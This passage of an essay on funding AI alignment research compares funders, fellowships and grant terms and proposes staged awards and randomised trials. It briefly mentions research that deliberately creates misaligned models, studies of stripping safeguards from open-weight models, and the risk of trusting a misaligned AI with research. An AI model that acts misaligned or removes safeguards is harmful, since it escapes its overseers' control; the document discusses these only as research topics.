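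ARIA's Safeguarded AI is much narrower. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes a plan to develop a mathematical language in which people, and later AI systems, can describe part of the world, state what would count as safe, and check a proof that an AI controller meets that standard. ARIA gave the theory work to teams from several branches of mathematics and computer science, including some led by independent researchers, and asked them for a shared definition of the language. Their results are more likely to fit together than those of 60 unrelated projects, but all the teams' work depends on the same idea. ARIA now lists several of the theory projects as closed, and the programme's current open call is for cybersecurity.

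### Funds for individuals and small projects

The Long-Term Future Fund used to be a major source of small grants to individuals. The bulletin reports that the fund made 100 to 200 grants a year through 2024 but only 20 in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. Its managers blamed the closure partly on institutional friction over grants to individuals. Its replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, started with about $1 million.

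Other funders have filled some of the gap. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, has made 1,276 grants averaging about $7,000 and decides on its smallest grants in about five days. Lightcone Commons, which uses a version of the S-Process, expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round and lets some evaluators make immediate grants on their own. The GTR AI Safety Fund, which a German investor launched in September 2026, funds people rather than set projects. ILIAD supports foundational alignment research, including work by people outside universities.

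The Corrigibility Research Fund funds only research on building AI systems that let people correct them. In its first round, it gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants. It has also paid $75,000 in prizes for completed work. With retroactive prizes, the funder doesn't have to predict which projects will succeed, but the prizes don't help researchers who need income while they do the work.

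University researchers have other options. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, closed three calls for proposals on AI safety in 2026 but had announced no winners by 1 November. AI Forge, an American government programme, offers about $1.5 million for a year of work on subjects including interpretability and control. The budget is generous, but a year is a very short time to try a new agenda.

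### How few funders there are

The bulletin's 2025 figures for eight funders total about $566 million for AI safety as a whole. Coefficient Giving gave $409 million of this, or 72 percent. Its share is forecast to fall to 54 percent in 2026, as the OpenAI Foundation enters with about $250 million and Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, aims for $200 million.

The effective number of funders, which is 1 divided by the sum of their squared shares, is about 1.8 for 2025 and 3.0 for 2026. This is how many equal-sized funders would produce the same concentration. Researchers whom Coefficient Giving turns down have more alternatives than they did a year ago, but not many.

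For a neglected agenda, the number of independent evaluators matters more than the number of donors. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's two main donors, also funded $29 million of SFF's 2026 round, so an idea that Coefficient's staff dislike can still get some of his money through other evaluators. But funders often share evaluators. Zvi Mowshowitz and Nate Soares were SFF recommenders in 2025 and are now evaluators for Lightcone Commons. JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, also advises Schmidt Sciences on AI safety. If these people share a blind spot, several funders could reject an applicant for the same reason.

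### Money from AI companies and their investors

AI companies provide only a small part of these grants directly. OpenAI provided about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services have contributed too. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, accounts for about 13 percent of the bulletin's 2026 forecasts. By 1 November the foundation had not published a list of its grants for what it calls AI resilience.

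Indirect ties are much more common. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. The other investors included Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss foundation now called Macroscopic. Coefficient Giving, SFF, Schmidt Sciences and Macroscopic together gave about 85 percent of the bulletin's 2025 total. It is unclear how much of that money came from Anthropic shares, because Moskovitz and Tallinn were already rich and no public record shows how much of their giving comes from AI investments.

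A donor with shares in an AI company might prefer agendas that suit the way companies already build AI. The public record shows little sign of this. Tallinn's stated priorities include speed limits and off-switches for AI, which Anthropic's shareholders would be unlikely to welcome. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* lists supporting conceptual work outside the big AI companies as one reason for its grant. Funders have still taken precautions. Coefficient Giving by default donates its equity in AI companies to a malaria charity, and the Astralis Foundation refuses money from major AI companies and their employees.

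### Which agendas get the money

Nobody has a reliable breakdown of spending by agenda. *Announcing Trace* reports that Manifund's grant database, Trace, covers $2.8 billion in more than 4,500 grants since 2003. But AI software assigned most of the subject labels, and Manifund (2026) warns that they may be wrong. Some totals are also guesses, because some funders don't publish their donations.

*A genealogy of AI safety* (2026) sorts a hand-collected list of grants worth $763.6 million by research direction. It assigns $326.1 million to field-building, $96.7 million to evaluations and only $1.04 million to interpretability, the study of models' internal workings. It concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023.

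These results mostly reflect what is missing from the list. It contains $177 million of itemised grants from Open Philanthropy's whole history, but the foundation committed about twice that to AI safety in 2025 alone. The figure for evaluations includes the entire budgets of the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes. The tiny figure for interpretability excludes the AI companies' own research and any grants listed under broader headings.

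Coefficient Giving, the biggest funder, does pay for ambitious theory. In 2026 it gave Resolution $160 million, one of the largest known grants, for a mixture of theory and experiment. That is about twice what it gave Redwood Research. But it chose an organisation with a well-known leader, and people with different theories will find it hard to get any of that money unless Resolution hires them or funds them from its small budget for outside grants.

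### The case for many neglected approaches

AE Studio, a software consultancy that uses its profits to fund unusual technology, made the best-known case for spreading alignment research across more approaches. It argues that researchers have explored only a few of the many plausible approaches, so the leading agendas may not be the best available. It therefore wants to try many neglected ones, which it calls taking "many shots on goal".

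AE Studio listed ten ideas, several of which came from its earlier work on brain-computer interfaces. One was to study how the brain produces empathy and build similar mechanisms into AI. Others were to train AI on human brain signals, develop provably safe model designs, and lobby governments to fund alignment. AE Studio called these first guesses and accepted that many might be ill-conceived. It also warned that some could do harm, since a device that makes people more capable would make criminals more capable too.

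The value of this strategy depends on how likely the extra ideas are to work. If a funder backs a hundred independent attempts that each have a 0.1 percent chance of working, the chance of at least one success is 9.5 percent. The funder would do slightly better to spend the same money on one agenda with a 10 percent chance. But if each attempt had a 1 percent chance, the chance of at least one success would be 63 percent. Nobody knows which figure is closer for neglected alignment ideas, and people's different guesses probably explain much of the disagreement.

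AE Studio's own programme has become more selective. Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* estimates that the programme has about 15 full-time staff and describes a search for methods that make AI both better aligned and more capable. One of the papers it lists is about getting a model to represent itself and others in similar ways, an idea from research on empathy. It is easier to get companies to adopt methods that also improve capabilities. But companies have their own reasons to develop such methods, so they are less likely to stay neglected than methods that make a model safer but less useful.

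### Whether funders prefer work that is easy to judge

Many people who seek or give small grants think that the large funders miss good projects because those projects are hard to evaluate. *We're building grantmaking.ai* argues that the established funders are best suited to large grants, past grantees and people they already know, and that this leaves out independent researchers and early projects. Some Manifund regrantors make similar criticisms. Lauren Mangla and Larsen both wrote that Lightcone Infrastructure struggled to get money from the usual funders.

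The foundations' own accounts partly support the complaint. Open Philanthropy admitted that it favoured areas its evaluators knew. Coefficient Giving now says that staff time is the main limit on its impact and that it will keep rejecting good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets. The bulletin estimates that Coefficient Giving has the equivalent of 75 full-time staff working on AI safety. Committing $1 billion a year requires each of them to allocate about $50,000 every working day. At that rate, one person can spend about a day on a $50,000 proposal from a stranger, which may not be enough to understand an unfamiliar agenda.

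Demand for small grants exceeds the money available. The first grantmaking.ai round received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, and the $1 million available paid for 33, at an average of about $30,000. But reviewers endorsed fewer than one application in six, which suggests that the amount of good work waiting for money is limited. Those reviewers may have preferred familiar work too, and we can't tell from the endorsement rate whether they did.

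### Reasons for concentrating

Some alignment researchers oppose spreading money widely because the field has no test of useful work as clear as a clinical trial. A lot of money could go to useless work that nobody can easily identify. New researchers would then learn from that work, and the people who produced it would review other proposals. Others reply that secure public funding has served mathematics well, especially in France. But mathematicians can judge each other's work by checking the proofs, and this is not enough in alignment because a correct proof about AI may rest on assumptions that no real system satisfies.

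Weak feedback is a problem for the favoured agendas too. If funders can't recognise good work on an unfamiliar idea, they may also be wrong about the ideas they know. Weak feedback is a reason to be careful about growing quickly and to look for agendas that can produce some checkable result along the way, but it does little to show that the current agendas are the right ones.

Projects can also be neglected because several funders have rejected them, so a regrantor who doesn't know why a project lacks money could end up funding projects that others turned down. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, explaining a grant to the blogging fellowship, wrote that other funders had overlooked it and that there was no "adverse selection" in funding it. He meant that their failure to pay for it wasn't a warning about its quality.

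Neglected agendas have fewer mentors because few researchers work on them. AE Studio expects most newcomers to struggle to produce useful alignment research at first, and it suggested pairing experienced engineers with established researchers who have more ideas than time. That works only where an established researcher exists. A funder that backed forty beginners on forty new agendas might leave each of them working alone and repeating mistakes that a colleague would have noticed. Resolution wants to put many strong researchers in close contact for a similar reason, and UK AISI's offer of an expert to talk to is a cheaper remedy. Neither fully solves the problem, since an expert from a rival agenda may steer the newcomer back toward familiar ideas.

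The best argument for the current emphasis is that experiments on existing models can teach researchers something soon. In its call, Open Philanthropy proposed deliberately producing misaligned models in the lab, so that researchers could learn to catch misalignment before it arose by accident. It also pointed out that AI systems near human level will come before those far beyond it. If powerful AI is only a few years away, a modest technique that works on the next few models may be worth more than a theory that would take twenty years to finish. This argument justifies giving such work most of the money, but a funder who accepts it can still put a small share into long shots in case the modest techniques stop working.

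Resolution disputes the assumption that experiments always give better feedback than theory. It argues that AI can now make real progress on theoretical problems, and that theory offers more ways to check an answer than experiments aimed at raising a test score. The first claim is plausible, since AI systems have recently proved major open theorems. Faster proofs would also shorten the wait for results that has counted against mathematical agendas. It would still be hard to show that the theorems apply to the AI systems companies build.

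### What funders have measured

The grant lists show what funders did, and most of the claims about neglected work are the opinions of people who want to receive money or give it away. No alignment funder appears to have published a test of how its grant terms affect what researchers do. Open Philanthropy described its 2025 call for proposals as "partly an experiment", but it wanted to learn how much demand there was for funding. Coefficient Giving's account of its faster decisions doesn't compare the resulting grants with those it made more slowly.

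Some funders already hold data that could answer part of the question. SFF has its recommenders' estimates from before and after their discussions, so it could check whether projects with one strong supporter did better or worse than projects that everyone mildly liked. UK AISI could track the 41 shortlisted teams it rejected as well as the 60 it funded. Manifund's public notes record why regrantors expected each project to be worthwhile, but somebody would have to judge the results.

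## Applying the evidence to alignment grants, fellowships and lab posts

Until alignment funders test their own grant terms, anyone designing a grant has to rely on evidence from other sciences. Some terms, such as letting grantees switch agendas, cost so little that weak evidence is enough to justify them. Guaranteeing someone five years of salary needs a better argument, because the money for the last four years could instead pay for four other people's first year.

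### Grants

A grant for an untested agenda should probably last at least three years. In the worked example of Manso's model, a new method needed three periods to catch up with a known one. Myers and Tham found that longer hypothetical grants hardly changed professors' plans unless the professors had tenure, but the professors in their study had salaries. Many independent alignment researchers live on their grants, so a longer grant also gives them income for longer.

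A funder can offer that security without fixing the whole budget. Suppose a project costs £300,000 a year, of which £80,000 is the lead researcher's salary. If the funder guarantees only the salary for the second and third years, it commits £160,000 instead of £600,000. It can then decide each year how much to add for computing and assistants.

Applicants also need to know when they can next apply. In *Funding Landscape of Early-Career Scientists*, Raptis, Gasque and colleagues (2026) surveyed 30 established researchers in heliophysics, the study of the Sun and its effects on space, and interviewed eight. These researchers said that predictable opportunities, rather than easy ones, had helped them become independent. NASA's early-career programme in the field funded 28 percent of proposals in 2022 but only 6 percent in 2024, when it made five awards after expecting to make eight to twelve.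 The survey was small and excluded people who had left the field, but a funder could easily follow the advice by publishing the dates and minimum budgets of its next two rounds. This would have helped anyone waiting for the Alignment Project's second round.

At renewal, the funder should judge the quality of the attempt. Otherwise it will probably penalise risky work, as NIH seems to have done. Reviewers could read the grantee's code, notes and abandoned proofs, question the grantee for an hour, and score the attempt before learning whether it worked. The order matters because the reviewers in Gallo and Schmaling's study let doubts about one part of a proposal lower their marks for unrelated parts.

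The conversation matters more than it used to, because AI can now write a long, plausible research log in an afternoon. It also helps with the objection that a diligent person could renew a hopeless agenda forever, because reviewers can ask what result would make the grantee give up, and be suspicious if there isn't one. Failed attempts can be useful in themselves. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), which offers up to $50,000 in computing credits, notes that negative or impossibility results can help establish how far a safeguard can go.

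People who lose a renewal should get a few months' pay. Raptis and colleagues cite a study by Bol and colleagues of recent PhDs with almost identical review scores. Those who narrowly won an early grant collected more than twice as much funding over the next eight years as those who narrowly lost. Another study they cite, by Yang Wang and colleagues, found that one near miss predicted a more than 10 percent chance of leaving the NIH system for good. Those who stayed went on to do better than the narrow winners, perhaps partly because weaker researchers had left. Pay during a wind-down gives a good researcher time to find another post or funder. Nobody has measured whether it also makes people bolder while they still have the grant. HHMI offered it together with other features, so its separate effect is unknown.

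Matching reviewers to the agenda is hard, partly because specialists tend to score more harshly than outsiders, as Boudreau and colleagues found. To adjust for this, a funder could rank proposals within each agenda, or have some reviewers score proposals from several agendas to show which reviewers are harsh. A very small agenda may also have no independent specialists. If such an agenda is mathematical, the funder could ask a mathematician whether the proofs are likely to work and an alignment researcher whether they would matter if they did. A rival researcher should be free to explain why they think the agenda will fail, but shouldn't have a veto.

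The order of review matters too. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on emerging technologies, reviews proposals in-house and sends only the strong ones to technical advisers, according to its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*. This saves the advisers' time, but a strange idea has to impress generalists before it reaches anyone who might understand it. A funder could send specialists a random tenth of the proposals it rejects early to find out what it is missing.

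### Fellowships

Most new alignment researchers encounter fellowships before grants. MATS, a nonprofit that trains alignment and security researchers, pays fellows $1,600 a week for 12 weeks and covers housing, travel and weekday meals, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. For its winter 2027 cohort, MATS also announced up to $16,000 of computing a month for technical fellows. Fellows with a strong project and a mentor's endorsement can apply for another 6 or 12 months, and MATS accepts about 80 percent of these applicants.

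Anthropic's fellowship programme lasts about four months and pays $3,850 a week. It originally ran for six months (Built In, *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*). Applicants don't need a PhD, published papers or machine learning experience (USC Viterbi, *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program*, 2026), so the programme is open to people a grant panel would probably reject.

The Future of Life Institute's Vitalik Buterin fellowships are much longer. The institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* describes five years of tuition and fees, $40,000 a year to live on and $10,000 for research expenses. A related award for postdoctoral researchers pays $80,000 a year, according to its *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships*. But the institute took no applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsidered the programme, and it hasn't said whether or when the programme will reopen.

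AI2050, a Schmidt Sciences programme, supports people who mostly have academic jobs already. Its 22 early-career and six senior fellows will share up to $16 million over three years (Kohlhaas, 2026, *Three SCS Faculty Members Named 2026 AI2050 Early Career Fellows*). Each senior award is worth $1 million (UVA School of Data Science, *David Danks Awarded AI2050 Senior Fellowship*), which leaves about $10 million for the early-career fellows, or roughly $150,000 a year each. In 2023 Schmidt Sciences offered early-career fellows up to $300,000 over two years, so it seems to have made the awards longer at the same yearly rate.

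| Fellowship | Length | Support | Equivalent per year | Who shapes the topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks, then possibly 6 or 12 months | $1,600 a week, plus housing | $83,000 | A mentor with an agenda |
| Anthropic Fellows | About 4 months | $3,850 a week | $200,000 | Anthropic |
| Buterin PhD fellowship (paused) | 5 years | $40,000 a year, plus tuition | $40,000 | The student and an adviser |
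| AI2050, early-career | 3 years | Research funding | About $150,000 | The fellow |

The short programmes are good at bringing people into existing agendas. MATS organises its places around mentors' agendas, and Anthropic gives its fellows some of its own highest-priority questions. Someone with four months should choose a method that gives results in that time, for the same reason as in Manso's model. More than 65 percent of Anthropic's 200 or so fellows have published work from the fellowship. That high rate suggests that few of them chose projects with a low chance of success.

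Short projects can still produce surprising results. Anthropic's fellows helped discover subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output seems unrelated to the trait. A fellow can try several odd ideas in four months if each experiment takes a week, but not if each idea requires inventing a new mathematical framework.

MATS's extension makes up for some of this. Fellows can have up to 15 months in total, and the extension's high acceptance rate makes the additional time fairly secure. But the extension requires a mentor's endorsement, so a fellow who concludes that the mentor's agenda is wrong has to persuade the mentor to support the alternative. MATS could let a researcher who works on a different agenda endorse the project instead.

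Long fellowships are rare. The Future of Life Institute lists 17 PhD fellows since 2022, compared with Anthropic's 200 fellows since early 2025. The total research time is more similar, with 85 years for 17 people working five years each and about 67 years for 200 people working four months each. But one person with five years can attempt projects that fifteen people with four months each can't.

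The Buterin fellowship also has a condition that may discourage risk. Fellows who, within two years of finishing, join a company racing to build human-level AI must agree to give away half their pay there, unless the company pushes for strong binding regulation. The institute wants researchers without financial conflicts of interest, and the condition probably attracts people who feel the same way. But many researchers would fall back on a job at one of these companies if their agenda failed, and the condition would halve their income from it. A funder that wants both independence and boldness could pay fellows for an extra year after the fellowship to give them time to find work elsewhere.

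### Stipends with few conditions

Some alignment researchers want funders to go further and give promising young people about three years of pay without requiring a research plan and with very little evaluation. They argue that a funder looking for a new approach can't ask for a technical description of it, because anyone who could write one would already have the approach. Applicants who have to supply a plan, they say, will describe something familiar.

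Others reply that a PhD already does this. A student with guaranteed funding and a relaxed supervisor has time to try two or more ambitious agendas and gets some mentoring. Supporters of stipends doubt that many supervisors are relaxed enough. The Buterin fellowship has required an adviser willing to support the student's work on existential safety, and a professor who wants a funded student has a reason to agree. One critic guessed that only one or two of about a dozen professors on the institute's list would really support exploratory work. A funder could check this guess by asking former students.

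A better objection is that newcomers need more than money. A newcomer working alone may have no mentor, no access to the best models and no way to notice mistakes. The evidence from other sciences doesn't answer this objection, since HHMI investigators and tenured professors had proved themselves before they got secure funding or jobs. The closest evidence for beginners is Wang, Lee and Walsh's result for Japanese assistant professors with block funding, but they had jobs, laboratories and colleagues.

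As a compromise, supporters of stipends have suggested that an experienced researcher talk with a candidate occasionally for a year, then recommend a stipend of at least two years based on how the candidate's thinking has developed. This would give the funder something other than a plan to judge, and give the candidate some company. It would also suit what *Why I funded PIBBSS* calls "Connectors", people who link exploratory theory with experiments and sometimes start new lines of research. Connectors can take years to develop, and few employers are looking for them.

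A popular vote would be a poor way to choose fellows. *Alignment Fellowship* proposes a two-year award for the three people who get the most votes from members of the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers. The winners would probably be people who already have a following, and candidates might spend their time campaigning.

In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Marius Hobbhahn (2023) favours funding small groups over independent researchers. Hobbhahn, who had just founded one such organisation, suggested giving up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 each for a year, including salaries, computing and an office. He argued that almost nobody with a family will accept the insecurity of independent research, and that many people work better in a team. A group solves the problem of isolation, but a year of funding gives a parent hardly more security than a one-year personal grant.

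Twenty stipends of $80,000 a year for three years would cost $4.8 million, which is 3 percent of Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution. At that price, the weak evidence seems enough to justify a trial, provided each fellow has somebody to talk to every few weeks, but it doesn't justify making stipends the main way into the field.

### Posts in AI companies

A company can see and reward a good attempt that fails, but it can also change its priorities faster than a foundation can. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be provided over four years. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved the team and reassigned its other members. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported that OpenAI had never delivered the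 share it promised.

Four years was a long commitment by the standards of any grant, but researchers couldn't rely on it. A promise with no yearly amounts is easy to postpone and hard to prove broken. A company that intends to keep its promise could publish how much computing its alignment researchers will get each quarter and let an outside assessor check that they receive it. A promise of one day a week for unconventional work is also easy to break when the next model release approaches, so a protected block of three months is probably safer.

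Most of the Superalignment team didn't need protection from unemployment. Leike, for example, was soon leading alignment work at Anthropic. Closing a team at a rich company threatens its research agendas more than its members' incomes, because their next employer will have its own agendas. A contract could therefore give researchers a few months to finish and write up their work if the company closes their team, and the right to continue it elsewhere unless it contains specific trade secrets.

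Freedom to publish protects researchers in a similar way. In the problem Gross and Bergstrom describe, outsiders can't tell a failed attempt from idleness, and secrecy makes this worse because it can hide successes too. When Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, he wrote that the company's reviews made it increasingly hard to publish on subjects he considered important. OpenAI disbanded the team he advised, AGI Readiness, which worked more on policy than on alignment. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was delaying some strategic papers on generative AI by six months.

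A company can review alignment papers to protect its secrets and avoid helping attackers, but still set a deadline of, say, 60 days and require a written reason for each refusal. It should also leave departing staff free to talk about their work. Until May 2024, OpenAI used its exit documents to threaten staff with the loss of their vested shares if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. It dropped the threat after *Vox* reported it.

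Companies rarely publish their promotion criteria, so it is hard to know how alignment researchers fare after a failed project. Written criteria may not matter much, since the Bank of America team in Manso's example avoided risk despite having permission to fail. Researchers will notice if a company has promoted nobody whose main project failed, and they will conclude that failure hurts their chances of promotion, even if the written criteria allow for it.

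### Spending £24 million

Suppose a foundation has £24 million for neglected agendas, a little less than the £27 million that UK AISI and its partners have raised for alignment research. Under a broad plan, it makes 80 one-year awards of £300,000. Under a staged plan, it spends £6 million on 40 one-year awards of £150,000, then £18 million to give 12 of the 40 recipients £300,000 a year for five more years.

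The better option depends on how fast agendas pay off and how well the foundation can choose the 12. Suppose one agenda in ten is sound, and a sound agenda has a 50 percent chance of a major result if it gets a five-year award. For simplicity, assume the small first-year awards produce information but no major results. The 80 awards then include eight sound agendas, and the 40 include four. If the review after the first year is no better than chance, an average of 1.2 of those four will get five-year awards. If the foundation keeps 60 percent of the sound agendas and 27 percent of the others, the average rises to 2.4.

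| How a sound agenda progresses | 80 one-year awards | Staged plan, useless review | Staged plan, informative review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadily, with a 13% chance of success each year | 1.04 expected successes | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Slowly, with a 2% chance in the first year | 0.16 expected successes | 0.6 | 1.2 |

If progress is steady, the staged plan does better only when the review is informative. If a sound agenda needs several years before anything can work, the staged plan does better even when the foundation chooses the 12 at random. The inputs are invented, but people who disagree about the two plans can use the table to find out why.

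The broad plan looks better if other funders will keep funding its best projects. In August 2023 four regrantors gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, which uses a mathematical theory of learning to study AI models. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever*. This shows that a small first award can lead to a large one. But Manifund chose the example while raising money, and a fair assessment would include all the other grants from 2023.

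The evidence for each choice in the two plans is mixed.

| Choice | Finding in favour | Finding against |
|---|---|---|
| Start 80 projects, not 40 | Graves and colleagues found that many winning applications would have lost with other reviewers, so a wider net misses fewer good ones | In Manso's model, one-year support favours known methods |
| Make first awards small | In Myers and Tham's survey, smaller grants slightly favoured unfamiliar projects | The same result could easily be due to chance |
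| Choose again after a year | Franzoni and Stephan recommend paying in stages when the chance of success is unclear | In Wu's model, a short failure on a hard problem is weak evidence against an approach |
| Give the 12 winners five years | HHMI investigators wrote 96 percent more top papers than similar scientists | Myers and Tham found no average effect of length on risk-taking |

The greatest danger in the staged plan is the review after the first year, which 70 percent of grantees will fail. If they expect the foundation to keep funding whoever has the best early results, they will spend the year on safe work, and the foundation will have paid for 40 conventional projects. Judging grantees on the quality of their attempts should help, but only if they believe the foundation will do this.

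Wind-down pay would make the review less frightening for grantees. Suppose the foundation made 11 five-year awards instead of 12 and gave each of the other 29 grantees four more months at the first-year rate, or £50,000. The total would be £6 million + £16.5 million + £1.45 million = £23.95 million. Making one fewer long award is a reasonable trade for giving the other grantees time to find a job.

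On balance, the staged plan suits neglected agendas better, because most of them can't show much in a year and few other funders are ready to take them over. The case is weaker for experimental work on current models, where a year is often long enough to show results. The five-year awards should go to people rather than projects, so that nobody has to keep working until 2032 on an agenda that no longer makes sense.

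### Tenure and short timelines

Few alignment researchers have tenure, so Myers and Tham's survey suggests that long grants may do little to make them bolder. But a five-year award that includes a salary gives an independent researcher some of the job security that tenure gives a professor, and the survey didn't test that. The survey's finding applies more directly to AI2050's early-career fellows, because an assistant professor with three years of research money may still have to impress a tenure committee in the fourth year.

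A more serious objection is that powerful AI might arrive before a five-year grant ends, in which case the grant's results could come too late. Foresight Institute gives priority to projects with concrete milestones in the next one to three years, while also asking for high-risk, high-reward work. Researchers can meet both criteria if their agenda can be tested early, but some agendas can't be tested that soon.

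How much delay matters depends on the chance that unfinished work becomes useless. Suppose that chance is 20 percent each year. A result after one year then keeps 80 percent of its expected value, and a result after six years keeps 26 percent. If every success in the staged plan came at the end of year six, a harsh assumption for that plan, its 1.2 expected successes would be worth only 0.31. The broad plan's one-year awards would be worth far more than that with steady progress, at 0.83, but still less with slow progress, at 0.13.

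Short timelines favour quick projects where these can succeed, but they don't make a one-year attempt at a five-year problem worthwhile. Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, so a funder can still put some of its money into slower work. Hobbhahn, who expected powerful AI by about 2033, wanted the field to grow early partly so that researchers could take on agendas with longer payoffs.

### When AI does part of the research

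AI systems can now prove theorems and write most of the code for an experiment, so a first look at an unusual idea costs less. Foresight Institute asks for projects driven mainly by AI, and prefers to fund computing rather than large teams. If AI halved the cost of a first look to £75,000, the foundation with £24 million could combine the breadth of one plan with the depth of the other, starting 80 agendas and still making 12 five-year awards.

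The savings will be uneven because AI helps most where someone can check the answer, as with a proof or a program that has to pass tests. Deciding whether a theorem is relevant to real AI systems still takes judgement, and eighty fast projects need more of it than forty slow ones. Researchers who all ask the same few models for ideas may also end up with similar agendas that fail together.

A funder with a large reserve still needs people able to spend it well. Hobbhahn made this point in reply to an older version of the argument that funders should save their money until AI can do nearly all the research. Those people will also have to decide which questions to give the AI and whether to trust its answers. It would be unwise to leave both jobs to an AI that might be misaligned. But the argument for saving does count against hiring large teams now for routine experiments that a model could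 run next year.

### Projects that could do harm

The reasons for tolerating failure all assume that a failed project wastes only time and money, but some alignment projects could do more harm than that. A study of how to strip the safeguards from a freely downloadable model may help its developers, but publishing the method also shows others how to do it. Thinking Machines Lab notes that the skills a model needs to find and repair security holes can also help attackers exploit them.

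Possible harm can make a risky project not worth funding. A project with a 1 percent chance of a result worth 100 has an expected value of 1, before costs. If it also has a 1 percent chance of doing damage worth 150, its expected value is −0.5. High variance is then no longer a reason to fund it, because the funder shares in the successes while other people suffer the harm. Funders shouldn't apply failure tolerance, golden tickets or lotteries when judging possible harm. A separate reviewer should assess it, and a high score for scientific promise shouldn't override a serious objection.

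Hobbhahn thought that funders could manage the danger by choosing leaders with a record of caring about safety and by limiting what they publish. He added that an organisation with less than about $50 million couldn't train a model near the frontier anyway. That estimate dates from 2023, and the argument doesn't cover a small team that publishes a cheap way to make existing models more capable or easier to misuse.

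A separate harm review can let a vague fear block any unfamiliar idea, since almost all work on AI could make some system more capable. Reviewers should have to describe who could misuse the result and how, and applicants should be able to respond or change the plan. Often the funder can keep the project and remove most of the danger, for instance by paying for secure computers or delaying publication. Thinking Machines Lab proposes training a model in defensive skills and then measuring how much it has improved at both attack and defence. A funder could make a test like this a condition of the next payment.

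### Randomising the terms

Funders could settle some of these questions by assigning terms at random. A useful trial would separate the effect of long support on researchers from its effect on who applies. Three funders the size of the Alignment Project, with about 180 grantees between them, could do this by sending invitations that differ only in how long they guarantee a salary. A third of the grantees would come from invitations offering four years, and the rest from invitations offering two. After choosing the winners, the funders would pick half of the two-year group by lot and extend their guarantee to four years.

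| Group | Invitation offered | Grantee gets | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 years | 2 years | 60 |
| B | 2 years | 4 years | 60 |
| C | 4 years | 4 years | 60 |

Groups A and B answered the same invitation, so any difference between them is a treatment effect of the longer guarantee. Groups B and C have the same terms, so any difference between them is a selection effect. Nobody gets less than the invitation promised. At £80,000 a year, the extra salaries for B and C would cost at most £19.2 million, and less if the funders would have renewed many of those people anyway.

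The funders could also tell a random half of each group that renewal will depend on the quality of the attempt, and the other half that it will depend on results. This would give a first indication of whether long support and lenient renewal work only together, as they may. A reliable test of the combination would need about four times as many grantees as a test of either one alone, if the effects were equally large.

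Each grantee would file a plan before the draw and could revise it for three months afterwards. Experts who didn't know the grantee's terms would then estimate how likely the original and revised plans were to produce a usable result, how valuable that result would be, and how far the work was from the grantee's earlier research. The funders would have their first findings within a year. After 18 months they could check what grantees were working on, since some might have changed their plans without changing their work.

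With 60 people in each group, the trial would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 55 percent in the share of grantees who chose a riskier plan. Detecting a doubling in the rate of breakthroughs, from 2 to 4 percent, would take more than 1,100 people per group. Funders could therefore learn from the trial whether the terms change behaviour, but not whether they produce more breakthroughs. To learn that, they would have to use the same measures for many years and pool their records.

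They should record at least these outcomes after two, four and six years:

- which agendas each grantee dropped, when, and why
- usable results, including documented dead ends that saved other people work
- whether the grantee is still in alignment, and where unsuccessful applicants went
- any harm, or any result the grantee held back to prevent it

Expert panels should judge the results without knowing the terms, and should include people from outside the field's main agendas.

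Alignment is a small field, so researchers will compare their invitations. Someone who hears about a four-year offer may not answer a two-year one. The funders could vary the invitations by city instead of by person, though they would then need more grantees to learn as much.

A foundation that can't afford any of this could start with wind-down pay. In the staged plan, it could promise four months' pay to a random half of the 40 first-year grantees before they settle their plans. About 14 of those 20 would collect it, which would cost £700,000 in total. With 20 people in each group, the foundation could detect only a very large effect on their plans, so it should publish the data in a form that the next funder can add to.
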